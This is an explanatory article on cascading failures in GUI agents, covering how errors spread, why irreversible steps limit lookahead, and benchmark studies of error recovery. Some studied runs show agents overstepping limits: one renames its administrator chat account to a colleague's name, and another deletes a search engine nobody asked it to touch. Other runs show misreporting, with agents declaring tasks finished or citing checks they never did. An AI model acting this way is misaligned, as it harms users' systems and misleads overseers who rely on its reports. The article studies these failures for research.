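# Cascading failures in GUI agents, and why irreversible actions limit lookahead

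## How a GUI agent works, and the argument about lookahead

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that completes tasks through a graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons that a person sees). A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as changing a browser setting or filling in an expense form. The agent then reads the interface and issues clicks, keystrokes and similar actions until it completes the task or stops without finishing. GUI agents are appealing because most software already has a graphical interface, so nobody has to build a special connection to each program.

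A GUI agent works in long chains of small steps, so a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it. Chess programs have long dealt with this problem by trying several lines of play, seeing where each leads, and keeping the best. That is harder for an agent whose clicks send emails and move money, because those actions may be impossible to undo. How much harder it is, and what could replace lookahead, are still open questions.

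The agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, decides on one action and carries it out, then takes a new screenshot and repeats. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps, commonly 15, 50 or 100 in published tests.

A little notation helps. Call $s_t$ the state of the computer at step $t$: everything that bears on what will happen next, including open windows, files on disk, records on distant servers and messages waiting to go out. The agent never gets $s_t$. It gets an observation $o_t$, the screenshot, which holds only what the computer happens to be drawing on the screen at that moment. The agent then issues an action $a_t$, and a transition $T$ takes the computer to its next state:

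$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$

The full sequence of screens and actions in one run, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2$ and so on, is the trajectory. (Strictly speaking $T$ depends on more than the agent. A colleague may edit the same record, or a server may time out, between two screenshots. The simple form will do.)

The difference between $s_t$ and $o_t$ causes a lot of trouble because two different states can produce the same screen. For example, if someone submits a web form and then presses the browser's Back button, the form may look just as it did before, even though the server has kept the submission. An agent that relies only on the current screenshot cannot tell whether the form has been submitted, so it has to remember that it pressed Submit.

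### Planning and grounding

The agent makes two decisions on each pass through the loop. In planning, it decides what to do next and puts that into words, such as "click Save". In grounding, it turns those words into an exact place on the screen, such as the pixel 1,412 across and 88 down.

Many agents give these jobs to separate models. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) describes one such agent, built at Salesforce with two universities. Its planner, a general reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3, proposes an action based on the user's instruction, the trajectory so far and the current screenshot. If the action is a click, a smaller grounding model uses the proposal and the screenshot to predict the coordinates. Key presses and typed text need no coordinates, so they go straight to the computer.

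A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, o3 working alone completed 23.0% of tasks within 100 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. With a grounding model called Jedi to locate targets on the screen, o3 completed 51.0%. The two entries may also differ in prompts and tooling, but 28 percentage points is a very large gap for the same planner.

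Small icons on a 4K display are hard to click accurately. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test built from professional software at high resolution, the larger GTA1 grounding model found 78.9% of text targets but only 38.9% of icons. Savarese and colleagues trained it with a reward of 1 if the predicted point was inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. Earlier methods had trained models to predict the exact centre of a button, which penalised other points that would have worked.

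The OSWorld-G grounding test includes a "refusal" category, where the instruction refers to something that isn't on the screen and the model should decline. Both sizes of the GTA1 grounding model scored zero in this category. So if the planner outputs an instruction to click a button that doesn't exist, the grounding model will probably click somewhere anyway.

Other agents, called native agents, use a single model to get from screenshot to click. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Claude work this way. A native agent can still choose the wrong action (a planning error) or miss its intended target (a grounding error), but an outsider has a harder time telling which happened. Native agents also have trouble with long runs, because the accumulated screenshots take up a lot of room in the model's input. Some designers keep only a sliding window of recent steps, and others keep a written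 description of the past. Either way, an agent at step 9 may no longer have the screenshot from step 3.

### An invented example: the refund of order 1043

Take an invented example. A shop employee asks a GUI agent to refund order 1043 in full and email the customer to say so. The agent works in the shop's admin site, and a faultless run takes twelve steps:

1. Click "Orders" in the menu.
2. Filter the list to show paid orders.
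3. Open order 1043.
4. Scroll down to the payment section.
5. Click "Refund".
6. Tick the box for all items.
7. Choose a reason from a list.
8. Click "Review refund".
9. Click "Submit refund".
10. Click "Email customer", which opens a message already addressed to the buyer.
11. Type the message.
12. Click "Send".

At step 3 the agent opens order 1034 instead. Nothing stops it, because order 1034 also has a payment section and a Refund button, and steps 4 to 12 are the same clicks the right order would have needed. At step 9 the agent submits the refund, which sends the money to the wrong person, and at step 12 it emails that person about the refund.

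Either decision could have caused the error. The planner may have misread the digits and written "open order 1034". Or it may have correctly written "open order 1043", and the grounding model put the click one row too high. The misplaced click is arguably worse, because the agent's record then wrongly lists order 1043 as opened, and the planner uses that record at every later step. The shop prints the order number at the top of each page, so the agent can catch the error, but only if it compares that number with its record.

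Only two of the twelve steps change anything that outlasts the browser window. Closing the tab after step 8 would leave the shop's accounts unchanged, but step 9 sends a payment and step 12 sends a message. Payments, sent messages, files and server records are all part of persistent state, and clicking "Back" doesn't undo changes to it.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks common in this field measure how often an agent completes tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. AndroidWorld uses tasks in real apps on an emulated Android phone. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum.

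OSWorld matters most here because Savarese and colleagues ran most of their agent tests on it. Its tasks are mostly modest, and Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), a page that tracks published scores, gives examples such as reopening the last closed browser tab and turning on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A configuration file sets a fixed starting state, the agent attempts the task, and a script checks the result. People complete about 72% of the tasks, while the best model in the original 2024 tests completed 12%.

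Agents now score well above the human figure. An agent from Intelligence Indeed, which can write and run code as well as click, has the highest officially verified score, at 90.2%. Yutori dates that score to July 25, 2026. Among models that work through the screen alone, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest verified score as of early August, at 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Alibaba reports 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max, the highest figure on Steel.dev's list as of October 11, 2026. GTA1 reached 63.4% in October 2025 with GPT-5 as its planner, so the argument about lookahead dates from a time when good agents still failed more than a third of these tasks.

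Some of the remaining failures are probably not the agents' fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. Usually the scoring script had rejected a valid solution; in the other cases the task was broken. Even a better agent can't pass a broken task, so broken tasks should make up a growing share of failures as scores rise. That leaves OSWorld with little room to separate the best agents. XLANG Lab has moved on to OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. Epoch AI reports that these take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

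A bigger limitation for this topic is that OSWorld's scripts check only the machine's final state, not how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by scoring subgoals along the way. If the refund task were a benchmark item and its script checked whether order 1043 had been refunded, an agent that refunded 1034, noticed the mistake and then refunded 1043 would pass. The shop would have lost the price of order 1034, and the loss would go undetected unless the script also checked the other orders.

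### The argument, premise by premise

Savarese and colleagues make their case about lookahead in a few sentences of their introduction. Two terms are needed to state it. A rollout carries a candidate action or plan forward, really or in simulation, to see where it leads. Lookahead means using rollouts to choose an action before committing to it. The argument then goes:

1. An early mistake in planning or grounding can derail the whole task.
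2. An agent could avoid this by rolling out full sequences of actions in advance and committing only to a good one.
3. Actions in a GUI often have irreversible effects on the state, which makes such rollouts impractical in real use.
4. So a GUI agent has to choose well at each step, without lookahead.

They draw a helpful contrast with mathematics. When a model works on a maths problem, the state is just the text written so far. The model can see all of it, and anyone can copy it, continue it in fifty ways and throw away forty-nine. These rollouts use only computing time. For a GUI agent, part of $s_t$ is on servers that the agent cannot see or copy. Unless somebody gives it a substitute, it can find out what $T$ does only by acting. Rolling out the faulty refund plan to the end would mean actually refunding order 1034.

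Savarese and colleagues qualify their claim. They call rolling out full sequences "one way" to avoid cascades, say irreversible effects occur "often", and conclude that these effects limit "the practicality in real-world use". They don't say that GUI agents can never look ahead. In the refund example, ten of the twelve steps can be tried without lasting effects. An agent could open an order, go as far as the review page, read the order number and back out. The conclusion in step 4 also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing can replace a real rollout, neither a copy of the machine nor a model good enough to predict what a click will do. The paper doesn't argue for that assumption. Its remedy is to sample several proposals at each step and have a judge, which can be the planner model itself, pick one.

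The account of where cascades come from also looks doubtful. Just before the argument, Savarese and colleagues say that agents are vulnerable to cascading failures because a task usually has many valid action sequences, some more direct than others. It isn't obvious why this would make them vulnerable. The agent could reach order 1043 through the orders list, the search box or the customer's profile. If anything, having many valid routes makes a task more forgiving, since an agent that strays from one route may land on another. The refund went wrong because nobody caught a mistaken step, and that can happen just as easily on a task with a single correct path.

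Having many plans available does not produce a cascade by itself, but it could plausibly contribute in two ways. A roundabout route has more steps, and so more chances for error. An agent might also switch between valid plans halfway through, for example by submitting a refund from the order page, then starting over from the customer's profile and submitting it again. Only recorded runs can show whether agents actually fail in these ways.

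The argument's other weak point is where Savarese and colleagues tested their agent. Premise 3 concerns real-world use, and it is hard to deny that some clicks on a real user's computer can't be undone. But their experiments on running agents used benchmark machines, which anyone can reset. OSWorld restores a known starting state for every task and can run many environments in parallel on one host. Those features provide most of what is needed to try several full sequences of actions, called rollouts, and keep the best. Some teams already do this, and the official results include a column marking entries that used multiple rollouts.

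So a good OSWorld score for a step-by-step method shows that the method works on OSWorld. It is very little evidence about whether irreversibility forced the choice of that method, because on those machines it mostly didn't. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the agent's mistakes would have done, since many of the tasks involve things like a browser setting that a second click would restore.

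Even in the benchmark, the reset misses a few things. Eight of the 369 tasks use Google Drive, which is on Google's servers, not in the virtual machine. Setup for these tasks sometimes fails because of network conditions outside the machine, and XLANG Lab allows testers to leave them out.

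## What a cascading failure is

A cascading failure is a failed run in which one early error causes mistakes in later steps that the agent would otherwise have got right. Anyone with a resettable machine can test for this by returning it to its state just before the error, putting in the correct action and letting the agent continue. If the later steps now come out right, the run was a cascade.

Whether a step is right depends on the computer's actual state and on what the user asked for. Clicking "Submit refund" is right when order 1043 is open but wrong when order 1034 is open. The clicks alone aren't enough to identify an error, since the refund agent's clicks from step 4 onward match those of a faultless run.

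### Failures that resemble cascades

A long task can fail just because it gives the agent many chances to make mistakes. Suppose the agent opens the right order, but picks the wrong refund reason at step 7 and misspells the customer's name at step 11. The first mistake didn't cause the second, so correcting the first wouldn't prevent the second.

An agent can also get stuck in a loop, for example by clicking a filter that doesn't respond, scrolling, and clicking it again. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this a progress stall in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*. A stall can start without an error, such as when a page freezes. They found that failed runs of EvoCUA-8B, a small GUI model, took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. Length alone is weak evidence of looping, because a failing agent often continues to the step limit even when it isn't looping,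 but the failed runs also contained more repeated actions.

An agent can also fail because of a single error at the last step, when there are no later steps for it to affect. For example, it might do eleven steps correctly, then click "Discard" instead of "Send" and report that it has finished.

These failures need different remedies. Looking one step ahead is enough to catch a bad last click, and counting repeated actions can break a loop. Scattered, independent errors require a better planner or grounding model. Rolling out a whole plan is most attractive against cascades, where the first wrong step looks fine and the problem appears much later.

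### Fault, error and failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies three terms from dependable computing to AI agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to.

In the refund example, the fault is either the planner's misreading of the digits or the grounding model's click one row too high. The error is the resulting state, in which order 1034 is open instead of 1043. The failure comes at step 9, when the shop pays the wrong person. Between steps 3 and 9, the run contains an error but no failure, and the agent can still recover by clicking "Orders" and starting again.

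One fault can cause two errors. The misplaced click, for example, leaves the wrong order on the screen and a false entry in the agent's record. An agent that fixes one still has to fix the other.

A run can also complete its task and still contain a failure, as when the agent refunds the wrong order before refunding the right one. Wang and colleagues account for such runs by separating task completion from completion within the rules, which requires the user to have authorised every action.

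Most papers on agents use "error" more loosely, to mean the wrong step itself. This is usually harmless unless a reader concludes that the error ends when the step does.

### How an error spreads

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows several channels at once. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

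An error spreads most directly by changing the state of the environment. The renamed account stayed renamed, and in the refund example order 1034 stays open. Later actions start from that changed state, however well the agent reasons. If the state is persistent, the change remains even when a new agent with no memory of the first takes over.

Errors also spread when the agent's history contains a false belief. The waiting agent had recorded that it had asked Alex, so it took the silence for a slow reply. Wang and colleagues use the word "contamination" for an error that an agent keeps and reuses, and found it in 74 of 95 failed runs. In 68 of the 95, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. These figures need some care because a language model did the annotation and the runs came mostly from teams of agents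 answering questions. More importantly, the sample contained only failures, so it excluded any run in which an agent used the evidence to recover.

A plan can make sense given a false belief and still carry the error further. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has asked someone a question may wait for a reply. The belief can also persist after the agent changes its plan. In 34 of the failed runs, the agent responded to the error, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed it. Wang and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the agent notices a loop and changes its next action, but keeps the belief that caused the loop and ends up in a different one.

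Finally, the agent can take steps that look right locally but serve the wrong goal, which Wei and colleagues call silent semantic drift. When the refund agent clicks "Refund" and a refund form opens, any check that compares the click with its immediate purpose will pass. Only comparing the page with the user's original request reveals the mistake. A sizeable share of the failed runs that Wei and colleagues examined ended with the agent declaring the task done, which fits this pattern.

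### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and one error is enough to fail the task. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$(1-e)^n$

With a 2% error rate per step, an agent would have about a 78% chance of finishing the 12-step refund task without an error. The chance would fall to about 0.16% over 318 steps, a length that runs on OSWorld 2.0 can reach.

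*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which success drops to a given level. The chance of success falls to 50% after about 34 steps at a 2% error rate per step, 69 steps at 1% and 346 steps at 0.2%. Once accuracy per step is already high, small improvements in it therefore make much longer tasks possible.

All of this leaves out repair. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, success becomes

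$(1-e(1-r))^n$

Repairing 90% of errors raises the figure for 318 steps from 0.16% to about 53%, as would making a tenth as many errors in the first place.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. Without outside help, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on OSWorld tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the three models on OSWorld, repairing 65.9% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. The median repair took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web. In one run, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed at the next step, and soon went back to the airline's site.

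The table puts these repair rates into the formula, keeping the error rate at 2%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 12 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.16% |
| 32.8% (web tasks) | 85% | 1.4% |
| 54.8% (OSWorld tasks) | 90% | 5.6% |
| 65.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld tasks) | 92% | 11% |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 98% | 53% |

Newer agents may well repair more. Even so, repair rates that look respectable on a short task do little for a very long one.

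The recorded runs also allow a rough test of the assumption that one surviving error is fatal. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. Partial repair was no better than no repair, as the formula predicts. But about a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded, so many errors aren't fatal. And 40% of the fully repaired runs failed, so the annotated errors can't explain every failure.

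### Where the formula breaks down

The formula's shakiest assumption is that errors are independent. An agent might never err on half its tasks and err on 4% of steps in the other half, perhaps because those sites print order numbers in tiny type. Its average error rate would still be 2%, but over 318 steps it would succeed about half the time, completing all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. The formula predicts a success rate of 0.16%. Raising an average per-step success rate to a large power can therefore give a far too pessimistic estimate.

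Errors within a run can also depend on each other, which usually lowers the agent's chance of success. An agent that can repair errors has to repair the first error and any others it causes. Without repair, the later errors make no difference, because the run has already failed at the first one.

Repairs aren't independent either. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses what it learned the first time. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to repair and recur within the same run.

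Error depth is the number of steps taken since the original error. An agent with a 25% chance of catching an error at each later step will catch 90% of its errors within eight steps. If that chance instead starts at 25% and halves with each step, the agent never catches more than about 42% of its errors, and success over 318 steps drops from 53% to about 2.5%. Some decline in this chance seems likely, because old screenshots leave the agent's input and new work builds on the mistake. Measuring how steep the decline is in practice would require recorded runs.

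Once an irreversible step makes an error permanent, the repair rate for that error is zero. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order at step 3 and then sees six screens before it clicks "Submit refund". If it has a 25% chance of noticing the error at each screen, it catches the error 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, the money is lost. (A shop can sometimes recover a payment, but this example assumes it can't.) If the agent makes a wrong choice at step 7, it sees only two screens before the click, and its chance of catching the error is 44%. The repair rate therefore depends on how many screens remain before the next irreversible step, as well as on how careful the agent is.

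Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of this race. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative. The improvement comes from contaminated runs recovering before they fail 25 times out of 30.

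In real tasks, the risk is less even across steps. In the refund task, permanent damage is impossible from step 4 to step 8 and almost certain at step 9. A check immediately before step 9 is therefore far more useful than the same check at a random point in the run.

### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

A more alarming result about compounding errors comes from imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copier's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

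$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the copier, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $T$ is the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the chance that the copier acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one mistake can lead to others. The copier can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a chance of about $\epsilon$ at each. Afterwards it may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step, of which there are up to $T$. Multiplying these together gives $T^2\epsilon$. For 12 steps and a 2% error rate, the bound is 2.9 extra mistakes, compared with 0.24 if errors never led to more errors. For 318 steps at the same rate, the bound is more than 2,000, which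 is uninformative because a run of that length can contain at most 318 mistakes.

The bound describes a worst case that some problems do reach, but that doesn't mean agents usually do. Ross and colleagues also give a gentler bound, in which the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the copier itself gets into, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the task's length. When it can't, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the length.

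Irreversible actions change this calculation. A competent person who takes over the refund at step 4 can click back and lose a step or two, but after step 9 they can't get the money back by clicking.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from recordings alone need not scale badly with task length, which corrects a common reading of the old result. The paper analyses copiers trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a copier for giving low probability to the action the expert took. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the shortfall grows only linearly with task length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copier uses one policy for every step, and some setting of the copier would match the expert exactly. If the total reward for a task stays fixed however long the task is, the shortfall doesn't grow with length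 at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs were no harder to imitate.

The 2010 inequality still holds, but Foster and colleagues showed that suitable training can make departures from the expert rare enough to offset the quadratic growth. Quadratic growth remains possible when the expert acts partly at random or when the model copying it learns a separate policy for each step. Neither analysis fits today's GUI agents closely, since many of them also learn from their own attempts. The bound is good evidence that errors can snowball, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often they do.

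### When a model reads its own mistakes

Language models can compound errors in another way, because their input includes the history of the run. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall any facts. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

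To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Smaller models also got worse over a long history with no errors. Much larger ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but past errors still lowered their accuracy.

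Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained to reason before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This considerably weakens self-conditioning as an explanation for failures in GUI agents whose planners reason at each step. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, and judged that about 20% of failures on the GAIA benchmark, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. But they identified these failures by searching annotations for repeated mistakes, which doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

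As a remedy, asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped a good deal, but it suits this task unusually well because adding the next number requires only the latest total. A GUI agent with the same short window may have no record that it has already pressed "Submit refund".

Later work suggests that deleting mistakes has a drawback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models repeat a call they have just watched fail, even when the feedback is perfect. Clearing the failed attempt from the context removes what prompts the repetition, but also the information about what went wrong. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes a different remedy, changing who appears to have made the mistake. Models seldom rejected a false claim in their own earlier reasoning, but did so much more often when the same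 words were attributed to a user or a tool. The change made them point out errors more openly but didn't improve their final answers, because they had often worked around the false claim without saying so.

In the adding task, an error exists only in the history, so rewriting the history removes it. On a real computer, the wrong order would still be open after the rewrite. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of this problem here. It studies agents that call tools and write code, rather than GUI agents, but they face the same problem. The researchers froze 319 runs of a grid-filling task two-thirds of the way through, at points where an agent had already entered a wrong value. They then edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

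The agent filled 66% of upcoming squares correctly when given a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. The note helped largely because it supplied the answer; a note that only pointed out the error had no clear effect. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along lowered the share filled correctly from 50% to 44%. This may be partly because the model thought the square was finished and never went back to it, but most of the loss was on other squares.

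In a second experiment, on simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues froze each run just after a change to a database. They separately varied whether the change had really happened and whether the agent's history reported success. When the change hadn't happened, falsely reporting success lowered task completion from 45% to 28%, compared with correctly reporting failure. When the change had happened, falsely reporting failure lowered completion from 49% to 38%. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. A refund agent that made the same mistake about step 9 would pay the customer twice.

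## Where errors begin and how far they travel in recorded runs

The argument about lookahead starts from the premise that an early mistake can derail a whole task. One example is enough to show this. How often it happens depends on where errors start in a run and whether they become harder to repair as the agent continues.

Ordinary recordings are a poor way to measure the effect of an error's age. An agent that still has an error after five steps is probably on a harder task than one that fixed its error at once, so comparing them would confuse the error's age with the task's difficulty. GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark from Alibaba Cloud, avoids this problem by starting agents at several points after the same error.

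### Starting an agent partway through a mistake

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Human experts found the step that caused each failure and gave it one or more of 11 labels. They also corrected any unrelated mistakes before that step.

Each test starts by restoring a saved machine and replaying the corrected opening, the mistaken step, and the next 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps of the failed run. The number of steps replayed after the mistake is the error depth. The agent under test then takes over, with the replayed steps in its history, and has until step 50 of the whole run to finish the task. The benchmark has 1,216 cases, or 304 different errors if each appears at all four depths.

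The table shows the percentage of cases each agent completed, averaged over three runs, and how often it detected the error when it took over. Bu and colleagues trained the RoTS models partly on examples of recovery.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 54.9 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 63.9 |
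| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 58.8 |
| RoTS-7B | 43.5 | 36.6 | 30.1 | 26.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7 | 30.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1 | 38.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | not reported |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
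| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | not reported |

Every agent did worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. Qwen3-VL-Plus fell from 55.1% to 33.5%, and Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 as its planner fell from 55.8% to 29.1%. Most of the drop comes early. Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 18 points over the first three steps after the error and only 3 more over the next two.

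It isn't clear what depth 0 measures, because Bu and colleagues describe it in one place as the point just after the mistaken step and in another as a correct opening with no mistake. If there is no mistake at depth 0, the drop in success from depth 0 to depth 1 includes the effect of the mistake itself. Comparing depth 1 with depth 5 avoids this problem and still shows a substantial drop. Qwen3-VL-Plus had 27% fewer successes at depth 5, and Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 had 34% fewer.

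These results suggest that errors get harder to repair with age. An agent with a constant 25% chance of catching an error at each step should do about as well from depth 5 as from depth 0, because it has nearly as many chances left. Real agents do clearly worse from depth 5. But the decline is much gentler than in the earlier example, where the chance of catching an error halved at every step and the agent would eventually catch about 42% of errors from depth 0 and less than 2% from depth 5.

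The benchmark doesn't show why older errors are harder. As depth increases, the machine drifts further from where it should be, and the history fills up with steps taken as if the mistake were correct. Bu and colleagues suspect that both lower the success rate, but every case changes the screen and the history together. Separating their effects would require extra versions of each case, such as the damaged machine with a neutral history. This matters in practice because an agent's designer can easily edit a misleading history but may have no way to restore the machine. Pakhomov and colleagues varied the two separately and found that a false history does harm by itself, but their agents called tools instead of using a screen.

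The results have other limitations. The replayed history comes from another agent and is converted into the tested agent's format, and an agent may find another agent's mistakes easier or harder to spot than its own. The conversion is the same at every depth, so it shouldn't cause the decline. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks, and the experts' review may have missed some of them. None of the tested agents is among today's strongest, so the decline with depth is probably more informative than the absolute scores.

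### Which errors agents notice and repair

Bu and colleagues measured whether an agent detected the error by using Qwen3-VL-Plus to check the first thought the agent wrote after taking over. Its judgments matched human judgments at least 96% of the time on a sample of 200. Among the agents tested, Qwen3-VL-Plus had the highest detection rate, at 65.4% of errors, while GUI-Owl-7B detected 5.9%.

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a repair. GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of errors both alone and with Jedi-7B locating targets for it, but it completed more than twice as many cases with Jedi-7B. This is probably the same grounding gap that held back o3 on OSWorld, since an agent that clicks inaccurately will also do so while fixing errors.

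Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 completed 40% of cases on average across the four depths, more than the share in which it noticed the error when it took over. In some runs it must have noticed the error later, or finished the task without ever recognising it. These results don't quite support Bu and colleagues' claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery.

The type of error matters at least as much as its age. The next table gives the average success rate of five agents across all depths. One error can have several labels.

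| Error type | Errors with this label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Grounding failure | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Unsuitable shortcut, command or tool | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge about the application | 31 | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
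| Misunderstood the task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Worked on the wrong file, cells or other data | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failed to stop | 13 | 11.1% |

The easiest errors to repair tend to show on the next screenshot. If a click does nothing, the screen stays the same and there is nothing to undo. Working on the wrong data, such as opening order 1034 instead of 1043, is near the bottom of the table because every later screen looks like normal progress. Agents completed only about one in eight of those cases.

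Bu and colleagues define the error horizon as the smallest number of steps after an error before anyone could recognise it. Their annotators marked this point in 300 failed runs. Many errors became recognisable only after several steps, whereas the recovery examples in existing training data mostly involve errors that are visible at once. In one run, an agent had to save a log of processor activity to the Desktop. It typed a plausible command but left out the folder, so the file went to the user's home directory. Nothing on the screen would have looked wrong until the agent looked for the file.

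The category with the lowest score has only 13 errors, so its exact rank means little, but it shows how a run can go wrong after the work is done. A user wanted Chrome to stop opening a certain website at startup. The replayed agent chose the right setting, then opened the search engine menu instead of stopping. Five steps later, OpenCUA took over and deleted Bing from the list of search engines.

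### Where failed runs first go wrong

GUI-RobustEval measures what happens after an error. The most detailed figures on where errors usually start come from 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The error that caused the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after another two-thirds of the run. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

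The recorded errors come early partly because the annotator's instructions were to record the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, so an early wrong assumption took precedence over a later step that acted on it. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step whose correction would have saved the task. The annotator's choice was within one step of theirs in 52 of these runs. Across all 88, the annotator chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs and a later one in 11.

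Of the 95 failures, 40 began with a wrong decision the agent made despite having adequate information. Another 25 began with a fabrication, such as a fact the agent had never looked up or a check it had never done. Only 10 began with an observation that the agent misread or dropped.

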